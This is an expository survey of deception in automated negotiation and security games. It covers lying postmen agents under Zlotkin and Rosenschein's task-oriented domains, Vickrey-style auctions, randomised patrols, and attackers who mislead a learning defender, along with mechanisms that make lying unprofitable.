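Economists expected bargainers to lie whenever they could gain by it, but researchers in artificial intelligence began by assuming the opposite. In the early 1980s, research on distributed AI, in which several programs work on a problem together, mostly dealt with programs that had a single owner and a single purpose. In Reid Smith's contract net, for example, a program announces a task, other programs bid for it by reporting what they can do, and one of the bidders gets the task. No program has a reason to misreport its abilities because they all work for the same owner.

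### The benevolent agent assumption

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) gave the name "benevolent agent assumption" to the premise that agents willingly help one another, and wrote that virtually everyone in the field made it. Researchers therefore asked how agents could best help one another, or share resources without interfering with each other. They did not have to ask why an agent would hand over its data or do a job for another agent.

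Many useful machines would not fit this description. An automated secretary arranging a meeting with another automated secretary has to represent its own owner's wishes. Vehicles from allied armies may have different goals, and vehicles from enemy armies may both gain by avoiding combat for a time. Even robots building a space station together can come into conflict over details, for instance when fuel runs low.

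An agent that can't count on goodwill can still sometimes choose well. Rosenschein and Genesereth had studied this in 1984 with Matthew Ginsberg, for agents that cannot communicate. Suppose one move gives an agent a payoff of 2 or 3, depending on what the other agent does, and another move gives it 0 or 1. The agent should choose the first move, even if the other agent acts at random or out of malice. But without communication, even agents that want the same thing have no way to settle on one outcome when several would suit them all equally well.

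The 1985 paper therefore lets agents make deals. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fair arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap, and the agents must carry it out. If the lists don't overlap, each agent makes the move it had planned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, each suspect gets 1 without a deal. If each lists every outcome that gives it more than 1, the only outcome on both lists is mutual silence, which gives them 3 each.

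The suspects reach this result without caring about each other. But they need someone to hold them to the deal, because each would still gain by testifying after promising not to. Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that promises are binding.

### One designer or many

Dropping the assumption split the field in two. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes the division. In distributed problem solving, one designer builds the whole system and can impose any behaviour that helps it. If sharing information makes the system faster, the designer programs every agent to share. In multi-agent systems, in the narrow sense the term then had, different people build the agents for their own purposes. Nobody can program all of them, so anyone who wants them to share information has to find rules that make sharing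 worthwhile for each one.

An outside observer can't always tell which kind of system is running. One designer may build agents that compete because competition makes the whole system more efficient, and selfish agents may help each other because they benefit. The difference appears when an agent could gain by behaving differently. Some researchers had proposed "social laws" for programs, similar to traffic rules, to spare them the effort of negotiating. Such laws work if designers build every agent to obey them. When the designers are independent, a law lasts only if none of them can gain by building an agent that breaks it.

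Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine representatives of several companies meeting to agree on rules for their software. Each company then writes its own agent, and nobody can force it to use a particular strategy. The representatives want rules that waste nothing, need little computing, do without a central decision-maker and favour no company. Above all they want the rules to be stable, so that no company can do better by secretly building an agent that departs from the agreed strategy. Without stability, the other properties may not last, because companies will start to spend effort outguessing each other.

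Zlotkin and Rosenschein also thought that game theory suited programs better than it suited people. People rarely choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it, whereas a program does, with explicit numerical preferences and no emotions. They conceded that programs lack the unlimited reasoning power that game theory often assumes. Their argument also depends on someone having written the strategy, as programmers did in the 1990s.

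### Paying the second-best price

A small change to the rules can remove the reason to lie. Suppose that whenever someone makes a long-distance call, the telephone requests bids from three carriers and picks the lowest. The lowest prices the carriers can accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute.

If the winner receives the price it bid, the 18-cent carrier has a reason to bid more than 18. It would like to bid just below its nearest rival, so it has to guess that rival's bid. If it expects a rival bid of 22 and asks for 21, it loses the call to the 20-cent carrier, although it could have carried the call more cheaply. The carriers will also spend money on predicting each other's bids rather than on cutting their costs.

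If the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid, a method economists associate with Vickrey, the 18-cent carrier receives 20 cents. Its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it gets. Bidding more than 18 could only lose it calls that it would have carried at a profit, and bidding less could only win it calls at a loss, when a rival also bids below 18. Each carrier therefore does best to bid its true minimum, whatever the others bid, and the cheapest carrier gets the call.

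The caller pays 20 cents instead of 18. This two-cent difference overstates the cost of honesty, because the cheapest carrier would probably not have bid 18 under the original rule. The general impossibility results for bargaining do not rule out this arrangement, because the caller covers the difference and does not bargain.

### The postman who hides a letter

Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents that each have a list of tasks and may gain by exchanging some of them. For example, two neighbours who drive their children to school can save trips by sharing the driving. Each can manage alone, so a failed negotiation leaves neither worse off.

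Their main example is a pair of postmen. Each starts at the post office with letters to deliver and has to return there. Letters weigh nothing, so only the distance travelled matters. The postmen can exchange letters before they set out. A postman's gain from a deal is the distance it saves him compared with delivering his original letters. They follow Nash's rule and choose the deal with the largest product of gains. If several deals tie, they take the one with the largest total gain, and if those tie too, they choose at random.

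Suppose the route is a loop 8 units long. Address A is 1 unit from the post office in one direction, address C is 3 units away in the other direction, and address B is on the far side, 4 units away. Agent 1 has letters for A and C, and agent 2 has a letter for B. Each agent would have to travel 8 units to deliver its own letters, but one agent could deliver all three by going once around the loop, which is also 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes, so each expects to travel 4 units.

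The letters are in closed sacks, so each agent has to take the other's word for what it has. Suppose agent 1 hides its letter for A and declares only the one for C. It now seems to need only 6 units to do its own work, so it can't be expected to accept a trip of 8. The best remaining deal is for agent 2 to go around the loop with the letters for B and C, travelling the same 8 units it would have travelled without a deal. Agent 1 then secretly delivers its letter to A and returns, travelling 2 units instead of the 4 it would have expected if honest.

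The lie works because there are only a few ways to divide three letters, and the agent can make all but one of them look unacceptable. A weighted coin removes this opportunity. In what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an all-or-nothing deal, one agent delivers every declared letter and the other delivers none, and the agents negotiate over the odds. Let a be the cost of agent 1's declared letters alone, b the cost of agent 2's, and c the cost of all the declared letters together. If agent 1 does all the work with probability p, it gains a − pc and agent 2 gains b − (1 − p)c. The product of the gains is largest when they are equal, which gives

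p = 1/2 + (a − b)/2c.

When both agents are honest, a, b and c are all 8, so p is 1/2 and each still expects to travel 4 units. If agent 1 hides the letter for A, a falls to 6 and p falls to 3/8. Agent 1 then goes around the loop with probability 3/8 and makes a secret 2-unit trip to A with probability 5/8. Its expected travel is 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 units, which is more than the 4 it expects when honest, so the lie no longer helps it.

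### Phantom letters and decoys

An agent can also claim to have more work than it has. Suppose two separate roads lead from the post office, one to an address 2 units away and the other to an address 1 unit away. Both agents have letters for both addresses, so each would travel 6 units if it worked alone. If they divide the addresses, one travels 4 units and the other 2. They toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each expects to travel 3 units.

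Agent 1 now claims to have another letter, for a house 3 units beyond the nearer address. Agent 2 would have to travel 8 units to get there and back, which is more than it would travel without a deal. The deal therefore assigns that road to agent 1, which delivers to the nearer address and turns around after 1 unit. Agent 1 travels 2 units, and agent 2 travels 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the invented letter a phantom task. Agent 2 cannot discover the lie, because it never handles the letter.

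The weighted coin works against this lie too. The phantom letter raises both a and c from 6 to 12, so agent 1 must deliver everything with probability 3/4. Agent 1 skips the house that has no letter, but its expected travel still rises from 3 units to 4.5. With probability 1/4, agent 2 has to deliver everything and asks for the letter that doesn't exist. A large enough fine for missing letters would deter phantom letters even on maps where they would otherwise benefit the liar.

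But a fine is useless if the agent can produce the letter. A postman who has to hand over an invented letter can quickly write an advertisement and put it in an envelope. Such a letter is a decoy task, which differs from a phantom only in that the agent can create it on demand. Decoys may be easy for software agents to create. A scheduling program that falsely reports that its owner is busy on Tuesday afternoon can add an appointment to the calendar if anyone checks.

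An agent can gain from decoys even with a weighted coin. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, a ring road 7 units long passes through the post office, and a short cut of 2 units connects the post office to another point on the ring. Agent 1 has letters for four addresses on the longer side of the ring. It can deliver them in 6 units by going out along the ring and returning by the short cut. Agent 2 has letters for two addresses on the other side and can deliver them in 4 units. One agent can deliver all the letters by travelling the full ring, so c is 7.

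If both are honest, agent 1 does the full round with probability 9/14. Its expected travel is 4.5 units and agent 2's is 2.5, a saving of 1.5 each. Now suppose agent 1 claims to have a letter for a house halfway along the short cut. Its own route passes this house, so a is still 6. But an agent travelling the full ring would have to make a special trip there, which raises c from 7 to 9. Agent 1's chance of doing the full round falls to 11/18. If it does the round, it skips the decoy, so its expected travel is 7 × 11/18, or about 4.28 units, 0.22 less than if it were honest. Agent 2 delivers the decoy if it does the round, so its expected travel rises by a full unit to 3.5.

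Agent 1 does not need to know where agent 2's letters are going. By the formula for p, the agent with more work does the full round more than half the time, and anything that raises c moves that probability toward one half. An agent that knows only that it has more work than the other can therefore invent letters for addresses along its own route. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that this lie may help the agent and can never hurt it.

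### When does lying pay?

Because of the short cut, the same letter adds no distance to one route and a lot to another. To find out which situations have this feature, Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify them by how costs combine. They write c(X) for the cost of doing a set of tasks X.

- Costs are subadditive if c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y), so that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. This is true of postmen who return to the post office. It is false if they can stop at the last address, because two addresses 1 unit away in opposite directions then cost 1 each but 3 together.
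- Costs are concave if extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. In symbols, if X is part of Y, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Database searches that share intermediate results have this property, as do deliveries on road networks without loops. In the ring example, the decoy adds nothing to agent 1's own letters but 2 units to the full set.
- Costs are modular if c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y), so that agents can save only on tasks they have in common. Sending faxes is an example if the only cost is a fixed charge for connecting to each number.

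Modular costs are always concave, and concave costs are always subadditive. The results also depend on the kind of deal. In a pure deal, the agents divide the tasks between them. In a mixed deal, they divide the tasks into two bundles and toss a weighted coin to decide who takes which bundle. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle is empty.

| Costs | Kind of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
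|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | never pays | never pays with a large enough fine | can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | can pay | never pays with a large enough fine | can pay |
| Concave | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |
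| Modular | Pure | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |

"Can pay" means that a profitable lie exists in at least one situation of that type, not that an agent will usually find one.

The central theorem is that if costs are concave and the agents use all-or-nothing deals, no lie benefits the liar, including any combination of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks. Honest agents split the total saving equally. With concave costs, inventing a decoy task raises the liar's own declared cost by at least as much as it raises the cost of the whole job, so the declared total saving does not fall. The other agent therefore gets at least as much as before, and its saving is real, because it carries out any decoys assigned to it. But the agents' true total saving can't exceed the saving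 from honest declarations, so the liar can't get more than its honest share. On the ring road, costs are not concave, and the decoy reduces the declared saving from 3 units to 1. The other agent's share falls from 1.5 units to 0.5, while the liar's true saving rises because it never delivers the decoy.

Under mixed deals, an agent can still gain by hiding a task, even when costs are modular. Suppose six addresses, A to F, lie on separate roads, each 1 unit from the post office. Agent 1 has letters for all of them except B, and agent 2 for all of them except F. Each would travel 10 units alone, and one agent could deliver everything in 12, so each saves 4 units if both are honest. Now suppose agent 1 hides its letter for A, where agent 2 also has a letter to deliver. If they use an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 saves only about 3.83 units on average. But Nash's rule also permits a mixed deal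 in which one bundle contains A and F, the other contains the remaining four addresses, and agent 1 takes the small bundle three times in four. When it does, it has to visit A for agent 2 anyway, so delivering its hidden letter adds no distance. Under this deal it saves 4.5 units on average. If the agents choose between the two deals at random, agent 1 still gains on average by lying.

This gives designers a reason to restrict the agents to all-or-nothing deals, although mixed deals offer more choice. The restriction does not increase the total distance, because with subadditive costs some all-or-nothing deal always does as well as the best mixed deal. However, it makes each agent's outcome riskier.

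### What the theorem takes for granted

The postmen can lie about which letters they have but not about the cost of delivering them, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that a single cost function applies to every agent. Each agent therefore knows what any set of tasks would cost the other. Without this assumption, an agent can benefit from lying even when costs are modular and deals are all-or-nothing.

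Suppose that a fax connection to any city costs 3. Agent 1 has faxes for London and Paris, and agent 2 has faxes for London and Rome. Each would pay 6 alone, and one agent could send everything for 9, so tossing a fair coin to decide who sends everything gives each an expected cost of 4.5. Agent 1 can't gain by lying about its faxes, but it can gain by lying about its costs. If it claims that a connection to Rome would cost it 6 instead of 3, sending everything appears to cost it 12, and Nash's rule gives it the job with probability 5/12 instead of 1/2. Its expected cost falls to 3.75, and agent 2's rises to 5.25. The impossibility results of the last section arise from private information about costs, and the postmen avoid those results largely because they have so little of it.

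The theorem also depends on someone enforcing the deals. On the ring road, agent 2 would travel 4 units to deliver its own letters, but must travel 7 if it loses the coin toss. It accepts that risk because the deal saves it distance on average, but once it has lost, it would do better to deliver only its own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that an outside authority prevents this. Someone must also be able to collect the fine for phantom letters. The calculations count only average distance, so agents that dislike risk might refuse the toss.

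Finally, the postmen can't harm each other, because the worst outcome of any negotiation is that both do their own work. In other settings, the agents' goals conflict, as when one robot wants an orange block on top of a blue one and another wants the reverse. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, analysed lying in a world of blocks and found that it can benefit the liar there too. Their conditions fit companies that meet to set a technical standard much better than the police and burglars, who have no work to share and don't agree on rules beforehand.

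### More than two agents

All these results are for two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended them to larger groups in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* (1998). They were thinking of coalitions that might form automatically on the internet, such as a hundred car buyers who negotiate a discount together.

The table stays the same for any number of agents. One theorem in the paper goes further and rules out all lies under mixed deals when costs are concave, but an example in the paper contradicts it. In the example, three postmen have letters for the same three addresses, on separate roads, and one raises its expected saving from 6.67 units to 6.96 by hiding a letter. The theorem holds for all-or-nothing deals, as it does with two agents. An agent can also still use the safe decoy lie if its own workload costs more than the average of the others' workloads.

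In larger groups, some agents may do better by leaving, even if everyone is honest. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have letters for the same two addresses, which would cost either of them 8 units to deliver. Agent 3 has a letter for an address on a different road, which costs 6. Together they can deliver everything for 14 units instead of 22, a saving of 8. Nash's rule gives each agent a third, about 2.67 units. But the whole saving comes from the overlap between agents 1 and 2, who could leave agent 3 out and save 4 units each. They gain by doing so even though costs in this example are modular, which is the best case for honesty. Carriers in the telephone auction could also gain by colluding. If the 20-cent carrier agreed not to bid, the 18-cent carrier would receive 23 cents, and the two could share the extra money.

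Yagodnick and Rosenschein therefore consider dividing the savings by the Shapley value. This gives each agent the average amount that its arrival adds to the total saving, taken over every order in which the agents could join the group one at a time. In the example, agents 1 and 2 get 4 units each and agent 3 gets nothing, so nobody can gain by leaving. When costs are concave, this rule always removes the incentive to break away, and no agent can gain by lying about its tasks either.

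Calculating the average takes a very long time for large groups because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. The agents can instead draw one order at random, which gives each of them the right share on average. So that nobody has to trust anyone else with the draw, each agent chooses an order, encrypts it and sends it to the others. The agents release the keys and combine the orders into one only after all the encrypted orders have arrived, when it is too late for any agent to change its choice to suit itself.

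If costs are subadditive but not concave, an agent can still gain from decoys under the Shapley rule, but it needs to know much more to do so. In a version of the ring-road example with three postmen, agent 1 expects to travel 2.83 units if it is honest. A decoy on the short cut reduces this to 2.72, but adding a second decoy elsewhere on its route raises it to 2.98, more than if it were honest. Whether a decoy helps depends on how it changes the costs of every subgroup, which an agent that sees only its own letters can't work out.

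The breakaway problem can be worse without concave costs, because sometimes no division of the savings will keep a group together. In another example with three postmen, each would travel 4 units alone, any two could do their combined work in 5, and all three could do theirs in 8. Any pair can therefore save 3 units, while the whole group saves only 4. Every pair would need to receive at least 3 units to stay, which would require a total saving of at least 4.5.

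## Randomised patrols and offenders who mislead police models

Unlike the postmen, burglars and the police have no agreement to enforce. The police can't make a burglar tell the truth, but they can choose where to patrol and how much to reveal about their patrols, and they can study where he has broken in before.

### Inspectors and treaty violators

Game theorists first studied this kind of problem for arms control, where an inspector can make only a few visits and a country may break the treaty between visits. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation worked out how the inspector should time the visits.

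Suppose a country could break the treaty on either of two days, and the inspector can visit on only one of them. The country gains 1 if it breaks the treaty undetected and loses 1 if the inspector is there. If the visiting day were fixed, the country would choose the other day. In equilibrium, the inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. Breaking the treaty on the first day then gains the country 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also gains it 1/3 on average. One time in three, the inspector has already visited, so the country can break the treaty on the second day and gain 1. Otherwise it keeps the treaty and gains nothing.

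Dresher treated the game as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss, so catching a violation counts as a success for the inspector. In 1966, Michael Maschler considered an inspector who would prefer no violation at all. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. If the two sides choose independently, the country breaks the treaty on the first day with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector instead announces that it will inspect on the first day with probability slightly above 1/3, and can be trusted to do so, the country does better to wait. The inspector then loses only when the visit is already used up, which reduces its average loss to about 1/3, while the country gains as much as before.

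### The security game

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) defines a security game as one in which a defender with fewer patrols than targets publicly commits to a probability of patrolling each target, and an attacker observes these probabilities before choosing a target. The attacker knows how often each target has a patrol, but not where the patrols will be on a given day.

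Write c for the probability that a patrol covers a target. If the attacker gets R from an uncovered target and P from a covered one, attacking it is worth

(1 − c)·R + c·P

on average. The defender's payoff has the same form, with its own values for a successful and a failed attack. The attacker picks the target that is worth most to it, and the defender chooses the probabilities with this in mind. If several targets are equally attractive, the usual solution assumes that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, because the defender could break the tie by shifting a tiny amount of coverage.

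In a simple zero-sum game, one patrol can guard one of two sites, worth 4 and 2 to an offender, who gets nothing if the patrol is there. If the police always guard the richer site, the offender takes 2 from the other. If they toss a fair coin, the offender goes to the richer site and gets 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average. Their best strategy is to guard the richer site with probability 2/3 and the poorer one with probability 1/3. The richer site is then worth 4 × 1/3 and the poorer one 2 × 2/3, so the offender gets 4/3 on average at either. Guarding one site more often would raise the offender's average gain at the other. Learning these probabilities, even from months of watching the patrols, doesn't help the offender.

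### Airports, trains and game parks

In 2007, the police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service later used similar software to choose which flights to protect, and the Coast Guard used it to plan patrols in ports. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) lists all three among the users of such systems.

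It is hard to tell how well these schedules work, because terrorist attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence. For the airport and the air marshals, evaluators mostly tested schedules against simulated attackers and asked security staff what they thought. The Coast Guard also had a team take the attacker's point of view before and after the schedule changed. These checks can show that a schedule is less predictable than the old one, but not that it has prevented an attack.

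Fare evasion is common enough to measure. In a trial on the Los Angeles metro, officers caught more fare evaders when they followed game-theoretic schedules than when they followed random schedules they could adjust. But a higher catch rate doesn't show that fewer people travelled without a ticket, which is what an inspector like Maschler's would want to know.

Park rangers in Uganda and Malaysia have used a system called PAWS to plan patrols against poachers. In field tests in Uganda, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas where a model had predicted more. This is good evidence that the model could predict where poachers set snares, but much weaker evidence about whether the patrols reduced poaching. The basic model has no term for whether patrols fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others.

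### Learning what offenders want

In a zero-sum game, the police know what an offender wants because it is the opposite of what the police want. Usually the two sides' values are not exact opposites. In an example from Gan and colleagues, one guard protects two sites, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either site, but the attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and only 1 from one on B. A failed attack is worth nothing to either side.

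A defender who knows this covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Each site is then worth 3/4 to the attacker, who goes to A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's values would cover each site with probability 1/2. The attacker would still go to A, and the defender would lose 1/2 on average.

The defender can learn the attacker's values by varying the coverage and watching how the attacker responds. If the attacker still chooses A when the guard is there 60% of the time, A must be worth more than 1.5 times as much as B. A few more tests would narrow the ratio.

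Real offenders also make mistakes, so researchers use models of imperfect choice. In the quantal response model, the probability of an attack on target i is

q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j),

where U_i is what attacking target i is worth on average and λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow these values. At λ = 0 the attacker picks targets at random, and as λ grows it almost always picks the best one. Suppose the patrol covers the sites worth 4 and 2 equally, so that attacking them is worth 2 and 1. The offender chooses the richer site 50% of the time if λ is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. The police can work backwards from past attacks to estimate λ.

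Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, report that a system for protecting ferries used quantal response, and that work on PAWS used it along with SUQR and SHARP, which are more complex. SUQR gives separate weights to features such as reward, penalty and coverage. SHARP adds a correction for the way people misjudge probabilities.

All these methods treat an attack as honest evidence of what the attacker wants or how it chooses. But the defender uses each attack to decide where to put the guards next, so an attacker may gain by choosing targets that mislead the defender. In mechanism design terms, the methods elicit private information without being incentive-compatible.

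### Imitating another offender

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, gave the name "imitative deception" to the simplest way of exploiting this. Gan and his co-authors analysed the same strategy that year. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, whose true payoffs are private, chooses a set of false payoffs to imitate.
2. The defender tries out various patrols, and the attacker responds to each as if the false payoffs were its own.
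3. The defender infers the false payoffs and commits to the best patrol against them.
4. The attacker chooses a target that the false payoffs would favour, and receives its true payoff.

In the example with sites A and B, the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1 to it, the same as B. The defender therefore covers each site half the time. The attacker then attacks A and gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 on average, twice what an honest attacker would get. The defender's loss also doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2.

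Lying reduces the attacker's payoff while the defender is still learning. When the guard is at A 60% of the time, attacking A is worth 1.2 to the lying attacker and attacking B only 0.6. An attacker that values both sites equally would choose B, so the liar has to choose B too in order to imitate it. Gan and colleagues leave such losses out of their calculations, reasoning that learning is short and the patrols that follow last a long time.

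The attacker also has to keep acting as if its false payoffs were real after the defender has settled on a patrol, since a sudden change would expose the lie. This is easy in the example, because an attacker that valued the sites equally would have no preference between them under equal coverage. The lying attacker can therefore choose A, and its record will not distinguish it from an honest attacker with those payoffs.

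Both papers prove that this example is typical. Whatever its true payoffs, the attacker can do no better than to make the defender adopt the maximin patrol, the one with the best worst case for the defender. The defender could have computed this patrol without knowing anything about the attacker. The attacker's best lie is usually to pretend that the game is zero-sum, as though it cared only about harming the defender.

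The proof depends on which outcomes an attacker can bring about by lying. A defender who expects an attack on one target will not leave guards at another where an attack would hurt less, because moving some of them would help. The expected attack must therefore be at least as good for the defender as an attack on any other guarded target. Within that limit, the attacker wants as little coverage as possible at the target it attacks. Less coverage there also lowers the defender's payoff, so the attacker's best lie leads to the maximin patrol.

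Sometimes the lie leaves a target completely unguarded. In an example from Nguyen and Xu, an honest attacker faces one guard who spends a third of the time at each of three targets. It attacks the third target, and both sides get 1/3 on average. The defender loses nothing if an attack there succeeds, but loses 3 or 2 at the others. If the attacker pretends to be intent on doing harm, the defender has the guard cover only the first two targets. The attacker then gets 1 from attacking the third, and the defender gets 0.

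The damage is limited because the attacker must keep acting on the false payoffs to maintain the deception. While it does, the defender has the best patrol against the behaviour it actually faces, so the defender can't do worse than its maximin guarantee. With sites A and B, the defender does exactly as well as if it had never tried to learn. If the game really is zero-sum, the attacker gains nothing from imitation, because no false payoffs would serve it better than its true ones.

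Nguyen and Xu also simulated attackers that could lie only within limits, averaging each result over 250 games with random payoffs. The attackers gained more and the defenders lost more when the attackers could lie about more targets or tell bigger lies. Finding the best lie for 160 targets took about seven and a half minutes, so the calculation is not much of an obstacle for an organized attacker.

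Outside security games, pretending to be hostile is not always the best lie. Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, but the one who chooses first prefers opera and the other prefers basketball. With Nguyen and Xu's payoffs, the second friend gets 1 by honestly going along to the opera, 4/3 by imitating an enemy, and 2 by pretending to prefer basketball whatever the first friend does. The last lie resembles the obstinacy of Abreu and Gul's bargainers. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that the second player in such games can always compute false payoffs to report that are optimal or very close to it.

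### Pretending to be careless

An attacker whose payoffs are known can still lie about how carefully it chooses. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, study a defender that knows the payoffs and estimates λ from past attacks. Their example has one guard and two sites, with these payoffs for the defender and the attacker:

| | Attack on site 1 | Attack on site 2 |
|---|---|---|
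| Guard at site 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at site 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

A rational attacker always chooses site 1, where it gets at least 1. The defender therefore keeps the guard there and gets 10, while the attacker gets 1.

Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin to choose a site before each attack. The defender infers that λ is 0. Against a random attacker, guarding site 1 would give the defender −45 on average, because an attack on an unguarded site 2 does so much damage, while guarding site 2 gives −9.5. The defender therefore guards site 2, and the attacker's average rises to 4.5. The attacker could get 10 by attacking site 1 every time, but it keeps choosing at random because the defender would soon notice the change.

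A liar can mislead the defender's model even when others carry out some of the attacks. Rangers usually can't tell which poacher set a snare, so they fit one model to all the poachers. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, simulated one rational attacker among others who responded honestly but imperfectly. For each of five patrol patterns, the defender learned from 50 honest attacks plus the liar's. Through its choice of attacks, the liar pushed the estimate of λ close to zero, which made the whole population appear to choose targets almost at random. The liar gained more when it carried out a larger share of the attacks, and gained most when the honest attackers really did choose almost at random.

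Rangers also update their models as new data arrive, so misleading attacks in one season affect patrols in several later seasons. Nguyen and Sinha simulated this over four and eight rounds. In each round, the defender fitted a model to all past attacks and planned a patrol, and the attacker then made up to 50 attacks. The attacker gave up some early gains in return for weaker patrols later.

The benefit of lying depended on how much the attacker knew about the defender's model. With 12 targets and four rounds, the attacker averaged 1.03 per round if it correctly assumed that the defender used quantal response. If it made that assumption but the defender used SUQR, the average fell to 0.41, and if the defender used SHARP, to 0.20. An attacker that did not manipulate the data averaged 0.03. Keeping the model secret reduced the benefit of lying by more than half in this case, but did not remove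 it. In one combination, the attacker did worse than an honest one because it planned for SHARP, the most complex model, when the defender used quantal response.

The attacker gained less per round over eight rounds than over four, because a misleading attack late in the game leaves little time to benefit from it. In all the simulations, though, a single attacker planned every attack and knew the payoffs and the history of patrols. Poachers working separately would find it much harder to mislead the model, especially since each would bear the loss from their own misleading attack while all of them shared the benefit.

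### Making the lie unprofitable

A defender that expects lies can change how it responds to what it learns. In the example with sites A and B, if an attacker claims to value the sites equally, the defender could cover A half the time but B only 49% of the time. The attacker must then attack B to act consistently with its claim. That attack is worth only 0.51 to it, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

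But the defender can't take one percentage point off B's coverage whatever the attacker claims. If it did, the attacker could claim that A was worth nine times as much as B. The defender would then cover A 90% of the time and B 9%, and an attacker with those values would choose B. The real attacker would get 0.91 there, and the defender would lose 0.91, far more than it lost to the original lie. The defender has to plan its responses to all the possible claims together.

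Gan and colleagues call such a plan a policy. The defender commits to a patrol for every set of payoffs it might learn, and the attacker chooses its lie knowing the policy. They give an efficient method for finding the policy with the best worst-case performance when the possible types of attacker are known. For unknown types, they suggest a rule of thumb based on quantal response, in which the defender responds less sharply to what it learns. Both approaches did better in simulated games than assuming the attacker was truthful.

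Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example with poachers in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. A ranger can patrol one of two areas. Black-market prices are equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2. Under type 1, a successful raid is worth 3 to the poacher in the first area and 1/3 in the second. Under type 2, it is worth 1 in either area. A poacher who meets the ranger loses 1. The ranger gets 1 for stopping a raid in the first area and 0.99 in the second, and loses 1 if a raid succeeds.

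An honest type-1 poacher faces a ranger who spends three quarters of the time in the first area, and he gains nothing on average. If he behaves like a type-2 poacher, the ranger divides the time equally and he gains 1. The ranger can prevent this by patrolling the first area very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be type 2. A real type-2 poacher then moves to the second area, which makes almost no difference to the ranger. A type-1 poacher who kept up the pretence would have to move there too, and would expect a loss.

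| Ranger's approach | Payoff against type 1 | Payoff against type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each type, if poachers were honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best response to each type, with lying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same patrol for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that discourages lying | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

Under the policy, the ranger gets 99% of what they would have got if the poacher had been honest. The policy is incentive-compatible, although the poacher never agreed to any rules. But the ranger must know which types of poacher exist, what each type wants and how common each one is. The poacher must also understand the policy and believe that the ranger will follow it.

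Gan and Xu's team prove that when there are many follower types, even getting reasonably close to the best policy is computationally intractable in general Stackelberg games, including games in which the follower has only three options. The problem becomes tractable if the policy can use more randomness and must leave no type with a reason to lie. The added randomness can also help the defender. Suppose one type of attacker wants only site 1, another wants only site 2, and a third will attack either. If the defender covers both sites equally and the third type always ends up attacking site 1, the first type will imitate it. If a coin flip decides which site the third type attacks, an imitator goes to the wrong site half the time, and neither specialist gains by lying. In the team's example, this raises the defender's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

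Nguyen and Vu's team use the same approach against attackers that pretend to be careless. In their two-site example, the defender could commit to guarding site 1 whatever value of λ it infers. An attacker that chose its site by coin toss would then get 0.5 on average, less than the 1 it gets by always attacking site 1, so it has no reason to pretend. In simulated games, their method led attackers to imitate a λ close to 10, the highest value allowed, and so to choose almost rationally.

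This defence depends on the attacker being rational. The defender would lose 45 per attack instead of 9.5 against a vandal who really did pick sites at random, an irrational adversary in Rehák and colleagues' terms. The defender has to judge whether strange behaviour is a trick or a real weakness, and can't tell from the attack data.

A patient defender can also discourage lies by waiting before it changes its patrols. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes research in which a leader that values the future fully gets honest responses from a follower that values it less. The lie about sites A and B shows why this can work. The attacker loses 0.6 immediately on a misleading attack, then gains an extra 0.75 per attack once the patrols weaken. Suppose it attacks once a week, values each week 10% less than the one before, and needs only one misleading attack to convince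 the defender. The lie is then unprofitable if the defender waits 24 weeks before changing its patrols, but during those weeks the defender can't benefit from what it has learned.

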